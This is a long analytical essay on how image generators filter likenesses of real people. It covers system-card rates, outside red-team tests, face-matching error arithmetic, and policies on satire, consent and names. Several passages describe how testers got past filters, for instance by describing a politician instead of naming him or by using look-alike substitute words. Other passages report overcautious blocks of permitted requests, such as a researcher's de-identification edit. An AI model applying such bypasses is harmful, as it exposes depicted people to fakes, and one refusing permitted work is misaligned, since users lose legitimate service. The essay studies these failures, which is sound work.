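OpenAI's card for Images 2.5, released on 8 September 2026, compares the two models it covers, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 on one set of adversarial prompts. The first three columns below give the share of prompts that ended with the user seeing an unsafe image. The last column, calculated from the card's figures for Sunburst, is the share of prompts blocked divided by the share either blocked or wrongly let through.

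| Policy area | Images 2.0 | Sunburst | Flare | Unsafe attempts blocked, Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 95% |
| Sexual | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 99% |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 96% |
| Abuse | 2.54% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 94% |
| Wrongdoing | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 78% |
| Other | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 94% |

Sunburst's overall rate is a third lower than that of Images 2.0, but OpenAI found no statistically significant differences in unsafe images shown. The counts are tiny. The political percentages fit a set of 282 prompts, and if that was the number used, the apparent improvement from 1.06% to 0.35% is a drop from three images to one. The new models may well be safer, but this test was too small to show it.

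The rates are not comparable across cards either. Images 2.0 showed unsafe images on 0.87% of attempts in the April test and 1.64% in the September test. OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or the safeguards between the tests.

OpenAI puts fabricated or compromising depictions of real people in the "other" row, together with religious figures, religious satire, attempts to break the safeguards and requests based on images. The rate for real people could be much higher or much lower than the 1.64% reported for the whole group. Some of the sexual, political and abusive pictures may also show real people, but the card does not count them separately. OpenAI's current image service therefore has no published rate for the most important error here, a harmful picture of an identifiable person reaching the user.

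Sunburst's safeguards let no extremist content through. Among the other categories, sexual content had the highest detection rate and wrongdoing the lowest. Nudity is visible in an image, but whether an image helps someone commit a crime often depends on how they plan to use it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the wrongdoing rate is based on roughly 32 unsafe attempts, seven of which got through.

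All these rates also depend on the automated grader. Taking the consensus of ten judgements, as OpenAI did in April, removes random disagreement but not mistakes the grader makes every time. If both the grader and the safety model fail to recognise a regional politician, a humiliating picture of that politician is counted as safe instead of as a miss. OpenAI acknowledges in the September card that the automated labels may be wrong. Neither 2026 card gives the number of permitted pictures the filters blocked, so outsiders cannot tell whether the one-in-five refusal rate for abusive imagery in 2025 has improved.

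### Permissive policies and leaky filters

When a service produces a picture of a politician, either its filter has failed or its rules allow the picture. Outside testers often record only the picture, so their results don't show which explanation applies.

In 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research institute at Columbia University, prompted six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology executives and other well-known people at a protest. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports that Grok, xAI's chatbot, generated all fifteen. Meta AI blocked only Taylor Swift. ChatGPT's 4o generator produced about half of them, including JD Vance and Kamala Harris. Google's Gemini was among the strictest in the tests until a release that October, after which it made realistic images of Swift, Joe Biden, Donald Trump and others. Sora blocked everyone who had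 not enrolled in its cameo feature.

The number of pictures each tool made, lowest for Sora and highest for Grok, reflects the companies' policies rather than the strength of their filters. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed adult public figures in ChatGPT, so drawing half of the people requested was not a filter failure. It is unclear why ChatGPT refused the other half. Some of those people may have opted out, the chat model may have treated a protest as too sensitive, or the refusals may have been false blocks. Only Sora had a rule against the requested pictures, and it refused to make them. If the Tow Center tried each person once, fifteen refusals in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%. CJR adds that Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, had used more sophisticated methods to get deepfakes past Sora's filter within a day of the app's release.

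In the same test, Grok and Meta AI both generated images of Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, that did not look like him. Poor likenesses like these can make a generator seem well filtered, even though safeguards did not cause them.

An earlier test is easier to interpret because the rules were stricter then. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried to get deceptive pictures of Trump, Biden and three European leaders from ChatGPT and Midjourney. TAG24's *AI tool creates deceptive Biden and Trump images* reports that ChatGPT failed about 3% of the time and Midjourney 40%. Most of the difference between ChatGPT's 3% and the Tow Center's "about half" a year later is more likely to come from the change of rule, and from a person at a protest being a milder request than a deceptive election picture, than from the filter weakening.

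The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested six image generators on election disinformation in spring 2026, and all six produced fake material. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reran the tests in October for *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* and found real safety improvements at only one company. Two others had made convincing fakes easier to create, and the other three had changed little, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

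*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the company that improved. In the first round, the slower of two ChatGPT versions marked a fake government memo as fictional, while the faster one did not. The same policy produced two results, so the filter was leaky, and OpenAI has since closed the gap. Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting in October after refusing it in April. Meta may have relaxed a rule, or its filter may be inconsistent, and the picture alone is not enough to tell which. Gemini was rated worse partly because its images no longer carried a visible watermark, which concerns labelling rather than blocking.

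Most of the Brennan Center's pictures showed events and documents, such as ballot stuffing and official memos, so they provide little evidence of how well a service protects a particular face. But Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that the tools sometimes added real officials whom nobody had asked for. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found that Google's Nano Banana Pro also added a real person unasked when it put the news anchor Nicolle Wallace into a fabricated broadcast about an assassination threat. Only a check on the finished picture could have caught this, as with the public figures that DALL·E 3 drew unasked, and only if Google's rules forbade fake broadcasts with real anchors.

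Grok is the clearest example of a permissive policy. During the 2026 study, it helped prepare deceptive material that most of the other chatbots would not, and it replied that election disinformation was not among its disallowed activities. Norden told Hendrix that this probably reflected xAI's published instructions, whose list of disallowed activities includes things like building a nuclear bomb but not election disinformation. In later runs, Grok complied without the remark. Better face recognition would not change this, because nothing in those instructions requires Grok to refuse. Ahmed wants election content added to the list.

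### Satire, news and consent

A ban on generating public figures would block some images that many people would defend. Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York made an advertisement in which an AI-generated Cuomo drives a subway train and washes a skyscraper's windows. CJR describes it alongside videos by Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, that show JD Vance as an oafish cartoon. Cuomo consented to the use of his likeness, and mocking a vice-president is an old form of political speech. A face matcher with a blocklist would stop both the advertisement and the videos, and it would also stop the developer who held a signed licence from the artist in the photographs.

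A filter that judges how a likeness is used can in principle allow these and still refuse a fake nude of the same politicians. With such a filter, the company doesn't have to decide who is famous, and people who will never be on a list get some protection too. When a user uploads a photograph of a private person and ticks the consent box, this filter may be the only safeguard left.

That protection is weaker when there is no upload. If a user describes a woman in words and the generated image happens to look like a real person, a filter without face recognition can't detect the match. It therefore can't apply rules that protect only real people, though it can still block content that is forbidden even for fictional people.

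### What the picture does not show

The main objection is that the way a picture is used depends mostly on things the picture doesn't show. OpenAI concedes in its 2025 card that users may find ways to harass someone that only the target would notice. For example, a picture of a woman standing outside a house looks innocent to any monitor, but it may terrify her if her former husband sends it and the house is her new address.

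Campaign advertising raises the same difficulty. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) covers AI-made attack ads from the 2026 midterms that feature such things as defaced Bibles and upscale dinners. A picture of a politician at an expensive dinner breaks no rule on violence, sex or hate. Whether it is deceptive depends on whether the dinner took place and how the ad presents it.

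Better models can't fully solve this. Suppose 100 users ask for the same realistic picture of a governor in a restaurant, in much the same words, and 20 of them intend to pass it off as real. The filter has the same evidence for every request, so it has to treat all 100 alike. If it allows the picture, it misses 20 violations, and if it blocks the picture, it wrongly blocks 80 requests. It could do better only with more information about the users or the eventual publication, and generators seldom have data on where their pictures end up.

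A service can avoid guessing the user's intent by changing what it produces. In the October tests, ChatGPT answered requests for election-fraud scenes with cartoons, which are less likely to fool anybody whatever the user intended. This is a disadvantage for people with a good reason to want realism, such as film-makers. Smaller alterations work less well. Ahmed found that some services quietly left out the one detail that made a scene incriminating, and that the detail was easy to restore.

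The other objection is that judgements vary. The two versions of ChatGPT disagreed about the memo, and OpenAI's grader takes the consensus of ten judgements, which would be pointless if single judgements always agreed. An identity filter is wrong about some faces, but its operator can set a fixed threshold and measure the error rate against photographs of known people. The operator has no such reference for whether an image is "compromising" or "satirical", and so can only compare the filter with a grader or a panel of people. The right answers also change when the written policy changes.

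OpenAI went back to filtering by who is depicted after filtering by use proved too contentious. In October 2025 it announced new guardrails for Sora after a backlash, especially from the estate of Martin Luther King Jr., over videos of historical figures. Graves (2025) reported in *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures* that the company recognised strong free-speech interests in depicting such people but concluded that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness.

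Giving people that control, whether through an estate's objection or ChatGPT's opt-out form, makes face recognition necessary again. Once a singer has opted out, the service has to block pictures of her whether they flatter or mock her. That means matching faces against a blocked list, which misses some likenesses and blocks some pictures wrongly. The 2025 card does not describe how OpenAI does this matching or how often it makes mistakes.

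## Lookalikes, soundalikes and namesakes

A service that has agreed not to depict a singer must decide which images show her. A photograph shows whoever was in front of the camera, even if that person looks just like the singer. Nobody posed for a generated face, so unless the user supplied a name or a photograph, the service can go only by resemblance, which people, software and courts judge differently.

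### Three ways to decide who is in a picture

The most natural standard is whether viewers recognise a real person in the picture, but this depends on who the viewers are. In *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's tests, Grother (2026) rates software far above people at comparing the faces of strangers. He thinks people may still do better with faces they know well, and with twins and siblings if the pictures are good enough. Fans know a singer's face well and colleagues know an accountant's, but a panel of strangers hired to rate pictures would not recognise the accountant. For a private person, only a few viewers matter, and a company has no easy way to ask them.

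Courts ask whether somebody used the person's identity, while software checks whether a similarity score exceeds a threshold. According to Bariach and colleagues, American judges have left the legal question to the jury, which decides whether the person is "sufficiently identifiable" for viewers to be confused. Bariach and colleagues build this test into their definition of a likeness, a depiction that identifies someone and is likely to leave viewers unsure whether it shows that person. Taken literally, the definition excludes a good caricature of a president, because nobody doubts who it shows.

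The three standards often disagree:

| Output | People recognise someone | Software scores a match | A court finds that someone used the person's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's identical twin | Strangers do, close family may not | Almost always | Only if the picture trades on the celebrity |
| A professional impersonator in costume | Often | Depends on the face under the make-up | Possible if it could mislead buyers |
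| A caricature | Yes, if it is any good | Often not | Identifiable, but parody has strong defences |
| A generic face in a singer's stage costume and set | Often | No | Possible |
| The soundalike in *Midler v. Ford* | Yes | Untested | Yes |
| ChatGPT's "Sky" voice | Listeners disagreed | Close, but other actresses scored closer | No ruling |

The verdicts on the twin, the impersonator, the caricature and the generic face are estimates from similar cases, mostly American ones.

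Courts consider things that a face matcher ignores. Ariana Grande sued the clothing company Forever 21 in 2019 over a model who, she alleged, looked "strikingly similar" to her and wore clothes and hair like those in one of her music videos. Face embeddings are meant to ignore clothes and hair, so a matcher might not have flagged the model. In 1992, a federal appeals court let the game-show presenter Vanna White sue Samsung over an advertisement that had no human face to compare. It showed a robot in a wig and gown beside a letter board like the one on her show.

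Intent can also work in the advertiser's favour. An Israeli coffee company hired an actor who resembled George Clooney, the face of its competitor Nespresso. Bariach and colleagues report that Israel's Supreme Court held that a reasonable viewer would see no likeness, because the advertisement was meant to ridicule Nespresso, not imitate Clooney. The company might have lost if the same actor had appeared in a different script. An output filter can analyze the actor's face and perhaps the scene, but it has no access to the company's motives.

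### Midler, Johansson and voices that belong to someone else

In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency asked Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial. When she declined, the agency hired one of her former backing singers, Ula Hedwig, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. Many listeners thought they were hearing Midler. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a federal appeals court held that "likeness" in California's statute means a visual image, so the statute didn't cover an imitated voice. But the court let Midler sue under the state's common law, because deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product takes part of her identity. A jury later awarded her $400,000.

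Hedwig was singing in her own voice, so a perfect speaker recogniser would have identified her and not Midler. Better recognition would therefore make a filter worse at catching this kind of imitation, unless the operator loosened the matching threshold. A threshold loose enough to catch imitators would also catch singers who naturally sound like Midler.

The dispute over Sky was less clear-cut. Sky was one of the preset voices in ChatGPT, and when OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o with it in May 2024, many listeners thought it sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI assistant in the film *Her*. Johansson said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked her to voice ChatGPT, that she had turned him down, and that her closest friends could not tell the voice from hers. OpenAI replied that Sky was a different professional actress using her natural speaking voice, and that it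 had never meant to imitate Johansson, but it paused the voice. The Washington Post reported that the company had hired the actress before Altman approached Johansson, which is evidence against deliberate imitation. Altman's one-word post on the day of the demonstration, "her", is evidence for it.

NPR had a speech laboratory at Arizona State University compare the Sky voice with those of about 600 actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others were, which leaves about a dozen actresses (2% of 600) who were at least as close. The software often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell closer. A threshold loose enough to match Sky to Johansson would also have matched it to most of that dozen.

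OpenAI's output filter could not have blocked Sky, because Sky was an approved voice. A company that uses an approved list has to look for soundalikes when it picks the voices. It can do this slowly, with human listeners and a lawyer, because it chooses them only a few times.

### When a model knows a face well enough to draw it

A generator can produce a recognisable picture of a person only if it has information about what the person looks like. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin et al., 2024) estimates how many training pictures this takes when the user supplies only a name, and calls that number the imitation threshold. It is a count of pictures, unrelated to a filter's similarity threshold.

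The researchers used three versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator with public training data, because training a series of models with more and more pictures of one person would have cost millions of dollars. They looked at 400 celebrities and 400 politicians who appeared in the training data with very different frequencies, and generated 1,000 close-ups of each. A face recognition network compared these with the training pictures, and the average cosine similarity was the person's imitation score. They then sorted the people by number of training pictures and used a standard algorithm to find the point at which the scores jumped.

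| Model | Celebrities | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 pictures | 234 pictures |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 pictures | 369 pictures |

Politicians probably needed fewer pictures because about twice as many of theirs showed them alone. One celebrity had 706 training pictures but appeared alone in only six, and the model still drew her badly. The thesis version, in *Towards Interpretable and Robust ML Systems* (Verma, 2025), adds a model that needed 648 pictures for celebrities and 309 for politicians. All these models are old, and the numbers do not apply to a model that someone has fine-tuned on a person or given a photograph to edit.

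The study is also one of the few checks on whether embeddings match human judgments of *generated* faces. Fifteen participants rated how closely generated pictures of 40 celebrities resembled the real people, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the imitation scores. This supports using embeddings to measure likeness, but the test was easier than a filter's task. The researchers chose half the celebrities from below the imitation threshold and half from above it, so many comparisons were between a good likeness and hardly any likeness, whereas a filter has to classify the cases in between. For 33 of the 40 celebrities (82.5%), the researchers correctly predicted from the number of training pictures alone whether participants would see a likeness.

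Generated faces also scored low, at around 0 for people with few training pictures and an average of only about 0.5 for even the best-imitated celebrities. A threshold set using pairs of real photographs could therefore be too high to catch generated likenesses that people would recognise.

### How errors grow with the list

Let *f* be the false match rate, here the chance that an unrelated face matches one particular person on the list. The face avoids matching that person with probability 1 − *f*. If the comparisons are independent, it avoids matching all *N* people with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one false match is

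$$P = 1-(1-f)^N$$

| People on the list | *f* = 1 in 1,000,000 | *f* = 1 in 100,000 | *f* = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |

When *P* is small, it is roughly *N* times *f*, so an operator that makes its list ten times longer needs a false match rate ten times lower to keep false blocks at the same level. The stricter threshold this requires will miss more genuine likenesses.

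Each extra face in a picture gives the filter another chance of a false match. For a crowd scene with 20 faces, the exponent becomes 20*N*. With 10,000 people on the list and a false match rate of one in a million, the chance of wrongly blocking the scene is about 18%, compared with 1% for a portrait. The real figure is probably higher, because small faces are harder to tell apart. Grother shows that shrinking faces to 32 by 24 pixels can produce high similarity scores between different people. An operator could ignore faces below a certain size, but the filter could then let through a recognisable politician in the background.

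The best face recognition algorithms have false match rates far below those in the table, at least on good photographs. NIST's one-to-many tests search for one face in a large collection. ID Tech Wire reports that an Innovatrics algorithm had a miss rate of 0.11% in these tests, at a setting where one search in 1,000 for an absent person returns a false match. NIST's largest test now has 12 million people in the collection. If an algorithm returned a false match in one of every 1,000 such searches of a collection that size, *f* would be about 8 in 100 billion by the formula. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor that placed first in several of the latest tests, says its errors on photographs from visas and border crossings fell by more than 40% from its 2025 entry.

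Grother added his own 2004 portrait to a collection of portraits of 12 million other people. Ten algorithms found it from later photographs of him, including one with his head turned 90 degrees, though a few other photographs gave weak matches or none. A test of one man can't establish an error rate, but it shows that a good algorithm can find the right person in a very large collection.

Filtering outputs is harder than a police search, however, because a detective can look through the top eight candidates, while a filter has to act on the score alone. In its one-to-many report, NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with a score too low to distinguish true matches from false ones. Algorithms have improved a great deal since then, but generated pictures include many of the conditions that still cause errors, such as turned heads, which according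 to Grother raise both misses and false matches.

There is less evidence for voices. NIST's speaker recognition tests compare pairs of recordings, so they do not directly measure how often the voice of someone who is not on a list matches a voice that is, but the same formula applies. If a speaker recogniser had a false match rate of one in 1,000 and the list held 300 voices, which is plausible for the "hundreds" that ElevenLabs blocks, about 26% of people not on the list would match at least one voice on it.

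### Twins, relatives and strangers

The formula treats every comparison as a fresh draw, as if each face had the same small chance of matching each person on the list. Relatives break this assumption most obviously. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, tested algorithms on 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins, many of whom had sat for portraits at an annual twins festival. They set each threshold to give one false match in 10,000 among ordinary people of the same sex. For five of the most accurate algorithms, the share of festival comparisons in which one twin matched the other was as follows:

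| Pair | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Unrelated people of the same sex | 0.01% |
| Fraternal twins of different sexes | 3–16% |
| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78–85% |
| Identical twins | over 99% |

Algorithms that were more accurate on ordinary people were no better at telling twins apart. A stricter threshold would not help either, because photographs of identical twins score almost as high as two photographs of the same person. Any threshold strict enough to separate twins would miss so many genuine matches that the system would be useless.

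Twins are common enough to matter on a long list. According to Grother, identical twins make up 0.7% of the US population and fraternal twins 2.4%, and about 58% of fraternal pairs are the same sex. In those proportions, a list of 10,000 people would include around 70 with an identical twin and 140 with a fraternal twin of the same sex. At the match rates above, about 180 people on the list would have a twin whom the filter mistook for them, whether or not the twin was famous.

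Hanaoka and colleagues suggest that software could tell twins apart by their skin texture in high-resolution photographs. This might help a service check uploads, but it would be of little use on generated images, because a generator can draw a convincing face with invented pores.

Some strangers look alike too. In 2022 a group led by the geneticist Manel Esteller studied 32 pairs of unrelated people whom the photographer François Brunelle had picked for their resemblance. Three face recognition systems all grouped the two people together in 16 of the pairs. Brunelle had spent years looking for such pairs, so the study doesn't show how common they are. But a filter with a longer list of people is more likely to include someone's double.

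Some users look more like people on the list than others do, so false matches can be spread much less evenly than an average error rate suggests. With a list of 10,000 people and an average false match rate of one in 100,000 per comparison, each user has a 9.5% chance of a false match if everyone's face is equally easy to confuse. If instead one user in ten has a rate of one in 10,000 and the rest never match anyone, the average rate is the same and the overall share of users with a false match falls to 6.3%, but each user in that tenth has a 63% chance. Since a person's face changes little from one picture to the next, a user who matches a celebrity once will probably do so again. A false match rate of 1% across all pictures could therefore mean that everybody sees an occasional mistaken refusal or that one person in 100 can hardly use the service.

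### Who resembles whom, according to the software

Faces are also easier to confuse within some groups than within others. Grother reports false match rates for one algorithm at a single threshold, which was meant to give about one false match in 33,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, the rate was one in 24,000 for those born in Poland and one in 1,550 for those born in Ghana, about 15 times higher. When a man from Poland was compared with a man from Ghana, the rate was one in a million or less.

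The number of people on the list therefore matters less than how many of them share the user's sex, age and ancestry. With a list of 100 young men from his own country, the Polish man would have a 0.4% chance of a false match and the Ghanaian man a 6% chance. The difference could shrink or even reverse if the operator listed mainly American and European celebrities, because the list would then include few people the Ghanaian man could be mistaken for. If the operator added Ghanaian musicians and politicians, the filter would wrongly block more ordinary Ghanaians.

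Searches of a whole collection can show even wider gaps. Grother reports that one algorithm, at a threshold that should have given one false alarm in 500 searches, gave one in every 16 searches for East Asian women and about one in 1,300 for Eastern European men, an 80-fold difference. Results vary a lot between algorithms. IDEMIA Public Security says that NIST put its algorithm in the top tier for fairness in false positives. Verma found that, among the models compared, Amazon Rekognition and InsightFace had both the lowest false match rates and the smallest differences between six demographic groups. Verma had dropped an earlier network, Facenet, because it struggled to tell apart people from certain groups. An operator can therefore reduce the gap by choosing its algorithm well, but it has to test for the gap, and none of the companies that run image generators has published such a test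 for its likeness filter.

Old reference pictures also make face matching less reliable for some age groups than others. In another NIST test that Grother describes, an algorithm failed to find 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys ten years after they were enrolled as young teenagers. It did best with people enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60. A filter that stored a child actor's face at 13 might not protect him at 23 unless somebody updated the picture.

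### The rates on generated faces

All these rates come from photographs of real people, and there is little evidence on how well they apply to generated faces. Bariach and colleagues note that generators trained on many people often produce average or indistinct faces. Such a face might be close to nobody in particular, or moderately close to a great many people. The difference would matter a lot for a blocked list, and only a test on the generator in question could show which is true.

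*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides limited evidence on false matches. The researchers trained an image model to stop generating Taylor Swift's face, then used the Giphy Celebrity Detector to check whether various attacks could bring it back. Across three of the attacks, the detector identified eight pictures as Swift that the researchers printed and judged to look nothing like her. The reported percentages are consistent with 50 pictures per attack, so this would be eight false matches in 150, or about 5%. However, the researchers had an interest in finding that their method had worked. The attacks were also aimed at Swift, so the faces may have kept traces of her that the detector picked up and people did not.

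The same detector did better on another set from that study, for which the researchers replaced Swift's face in 50 pictures with invented faces, making six versions of each picture. The detector did not list Swift among its 20 best guesses for any of the 300 versions. It may still have matched some of them to other celebrities, which the researchers did not count. Together, the two results suggest that a false match rate measured on arbitrary faces could be far too low for the pictures a filter most needs to judge, which are those that come close to showing a real person but don't.

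For generated voices, the comparable experiment would be to create several thousand voices from written descriptions, run them against a no-go list and have listeners check the matches. ElevenLabs and OpenAI could both do this, but neither has published a result.

### Names

A name identifies a person less precisely than a face does. In spring 2024, AlgorithmWatch tested Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 3 with the names of German candidates for the European Parliament and collected 8,700 images. Midjourney refused any prompt containing "Trump", so the many other people with that surname could not generate a picture with their family name on it. The three tools also failed to produce 40 of the requested images, less than 0.5%, without explanation. Nearly all of these failures were for prompts in German. The low rate is somewhat reassuring, but the test used the names of only a few hundred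 politicians.

Blocking a list of names can also restrict people without protecting anybody. If a model has seen too few pictures of a regional politician to draw her, blocking her name only affects other people who share it. AlgorithmWatch's candidates were relieved that the tools produced no realistic fakes of them. One of them, Alexandra Geese, considered herself lucky because the generators sometimes drew geese.

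Variant spellings create the opposite problem, because a blocklist that contained only one spelling of a name would miss the other. Verma and colleagues were surprised at how well Stable Diffusion drew the actress Thandiwe Newton, who had only 172 training pictures under that name. She had another 12,177 as Thandie Newton, and the model treated the two spellings almost alike.

A service could respond to a famous name in a prompt by checking the picture instead of refusing the request. If a prompt mentions Trump, the service generates the picture and compares any faces in it with Donald Trump and other famous people of that name. A picture of somebody's uncle who shares the surname passes. The service generates a few pictures that it then discards, and it still has to recognise the famous faces, but it no longer refuses requests because of a surname alone.

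Policies can misfire even when a filter identifies the right person. Xiang and colleagues needed pictures in which Swift's face had been replaced with an invented one, to train their model to forget her. In September 2026 they asked a GPT-based image service to remove her identity from a photograph, but a check on the finished picture blocked the result. When they described the task explicitly as de-identifying a face, a check on the request blocked it under a rule about public figures. If the rule is meant to prevent likenesses of Swift, it had the opposite effect here, because it stopped the researchers from removing one.

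Blocking the finished picture may be defensible. If the edit had failed and the face still looked like Swift, the filter identified her correctly. Refusing the request is harder to justify. Perhaps the company worried that users would ask for de-identification and get a usable fake, or perhaps a classifier detected a famous face in an upload and the system checked nothing else. Two requests are too few to show how often this happens.

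### Whose face is it to use?

Suppose a woman looks so much like a singer that the matcher cannot tell them apart, and the singer has opted out. When the woman uploads a photograph of herself to make a birthday card, the service refuses, and it will refuse her next photograph too. The refusal does not benefit the singer, and the woman has broken no rule. Even a court that followed *Midler* would object only if somebody passed her off as the singer.

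Wrongly blocking a birthday card does trivial harm compared with missing a likeness, which can humiliate the person shown in front of thousands of viewers. An operator could reasonably accept many false blocks to prevent one sexual fake. False blocks are harder to justify when they affect a professional impersonator or an actress who needs the service for her work, especially if the filter would only have stopped a harmless picture of the singer at a barbecue. There is a good case for loose matching where the content is harmful and strict matching everywhere else.

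An appeal could fix some of the false blocks. The woman could record a short live video, as voice services already ask speakers to do, and the service could check that she is the person in her photograph and exempt her. But the exemption would rely on the same matcher that confused her with the singer, so she could then upload the singer's photographs and the matcher would accept them as hers. The service could limit this by exempting only pictures she takes live in its app, and by still applying its rules on deceptive or sexual content to her. She would still have to hand over biometric data to correct the service's mistake.

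Consent is easier to prove when the person in the picture really is the celebrity. A singer who has opted out could authorise her record company's account. With that option, the developer who held a signed licence would not have been refused. An identity document would be enough to prove a name. Users also need to know which rule blocked their request, but AlgorithmWatch got no explanation from the tools and no answers from Midjourney or OpenAI.

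OpenAI withdrew the Sky voice because it sounded like someone more famous, even though the actress had consented to the recording and nobody needed a live check to establish that the voice was hers. An appeal would not have saved it either. If companies settle every such dispute by removing the less famous voice, actors who resemble a star will find it harder to get work. Their only protection is evidence of how the company chose the voice, such as the casting notice, the studio directions and the contract dates. Companies can keep these records at almost no cost.

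## Requests that describe a person without naming them

A user can get around a list of forbidden names by describing the person instead, for example by their office, best-known role or appearance. A person has only a few names and spellings but any number of descriptions, so no list can cover them all. A language model that checks prompts can do better because it may identify whom a description fits. But a vaguer description fits more people, so blocking it would also block more innocent requests.

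A face matcher avoids this problem because it never reads the request. If one user names a senator, another describes her, and both get the same picture, the matcher gives it the same score both times. The chance that a request ends in a missed likeness is a product of three others:

$$P(\text{missed likeness})=P(\text{prompt passes})\times P(\text{likeness}\mid\text{prompt passes})\times P(\text{output filter misses it})$$

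When a strict service receives a famous name, the first factor is close to zero, so the output filter adds little. The filter adds most when the service receives a description, because the first factor is then close to one and the result depends on how well the generator draws the person and how reliably the filter recognises her.

The wording can still affect an output filter indirectly. An image generated from a description may resemble the person less closely than one generated from a name. Viewers might recognise the senator partly from her clothes and surroundings, even though her face scores below the filter's threshold. And if the filter is a general model that receives the request along with the picture, it lacks its best clue, the name.

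Indirect requests mostly threaten famous people, because generators have seldom learned anyone else's face.

In 2023, OpenAI's testers got DALL·E 3 to draw well-known people with key words that suggested their identity. OpenAI found the same weakness with sexual and violent pictures, where testers replaced a forbidden word with a harmless one that looks the same when drawn. It concluded that checks on prompts alone were not enough.

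### Outside tests in 2024 and 2025

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* covers a test from February 2024, separate from the one in which ChatGPT failed about 3% of the time. Researchers tried 40 prompts about the US presidential election on four image generators. Half the prompts put Donald Trump or Joe Biden in a compromising situation, and the rest concerned voting. The researchers sent each prompt as written and then reworded it five times, sometimes by describing the candidate. A run counted as a failure if either round produced a picture that at least two of three researchers found realistic and misleading.

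The tools failed in 41% of the 160 runs. With the candidates, however, ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator never failed in 20 runs each, while Midjourney failed in 65%. Zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%, but each run included several attempts, so the result is stronger evidence than 20 single requests would be. Midjourney's rules at the time banned pictures of politicians only if they were misleading or meant to influence an election, so its 65% does not measure how well an identity filter works.

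DreamStudio, the fourth tool, had weak rules and rarely refused anything. It still failed in only 35% of all its runs because, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate points out, many of its pictures had obvious errors. The Center gives no separate rate for indirect requests because it combined them with requests that used names and other kinds of rewording.

OpenAI's Sora is a cleaner case because its rules barred public figures who had not enrolled. *OpenAI’s Sora*, an analysis for NewsGuard by Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), reports that on 10 October 2025 Sora blocked requests naming Volodymyr Zelensky but produced videos of a man resembling him in response to requests that described his role. Repeat attempts on several accounts on 15 and 16 October failed, as did indirect requests for Trump and Elon Musk. OpenAI may have closed the gap by then, since CJR had noted on 9 October that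 Sora's restrictions were tightening. The test shows that an indirect request could work, but with one success and so few people tried, it gives little indication of how often.

### Sony AI's benchmark

Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test for Sony AI, Sony's research division. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, published in July 2026, covers 14 image models tested that March. Eleven were hosted services from Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Runway and Stability AI. The other three were open-weight models that the researchers ran themselves, with no filter.

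The benchmark covers 201 subjects: 46 celebrities, with the rest fictional characters and company logos. Each subject has nine prompts, three that name it and six that only describe it, in short descriptions, longer ones or lists of keywords. That makes 1,809 prompts, including 414 about celebrities, 276 of which don't name them. An openly available language model wrote the descriptions. The researchers generated two images per prompt unless the service refused.

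They report two measures. The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the service declined because of their content. The rate of recognisable output is the share of all prompts, including refused ones, that produced a picture in which an automated detector found a known person, character or logo. A service can score low on the second measure either by refusing many prompts or by producing poor likenesses.

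Runway's Gen-4 Image and Amazon's Nova Canvas and Titan Image G2 refused about 80% of requests that gave a name. These three services hardly ever refused requests for logos, which were 39 of the 201 subjects (19%), but they refused nearly every other named request, including those for celebrities. Stability AI's services refused around 1% of all prompts.

Descriptions got through far more often. Averaged over the 14 models, services refused only 7–8% of indirect requests, and 27–28% gave recognisable output, compared with about 50% for requests by name. The three open-weight models refused nothing, so the average for the hosted services alone is a little higher, at roughly 9–10%. These figures cover all five categories, though, and celebrities differ sharply from the others. For the longer descriptions, the averages were:

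| Subject | Refused | Recognisable output |
|---|---|---|
| Superheroes and villains | 15% | 48% |
| Logos | 2% | 31% |
| Video game characters | 8% | 28% |
| Cartoon and comic characters | 9% | 27% |
| Celebrities | 6% | 8% |

Short descriptions and keyword lists gave almost the same results for celebrities, with 4–6% of requests refused and 7–8% producing a recognisable picture. The remaining requests, roughly 86–89%, produced pictures in which the detector recognised nobody.

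As with false matches, the rate may differ widely between people. An average of 8% could mean that four of the 46 celebrities appear nearly every time and the others never do.

### Why so few celebrities were recognisable

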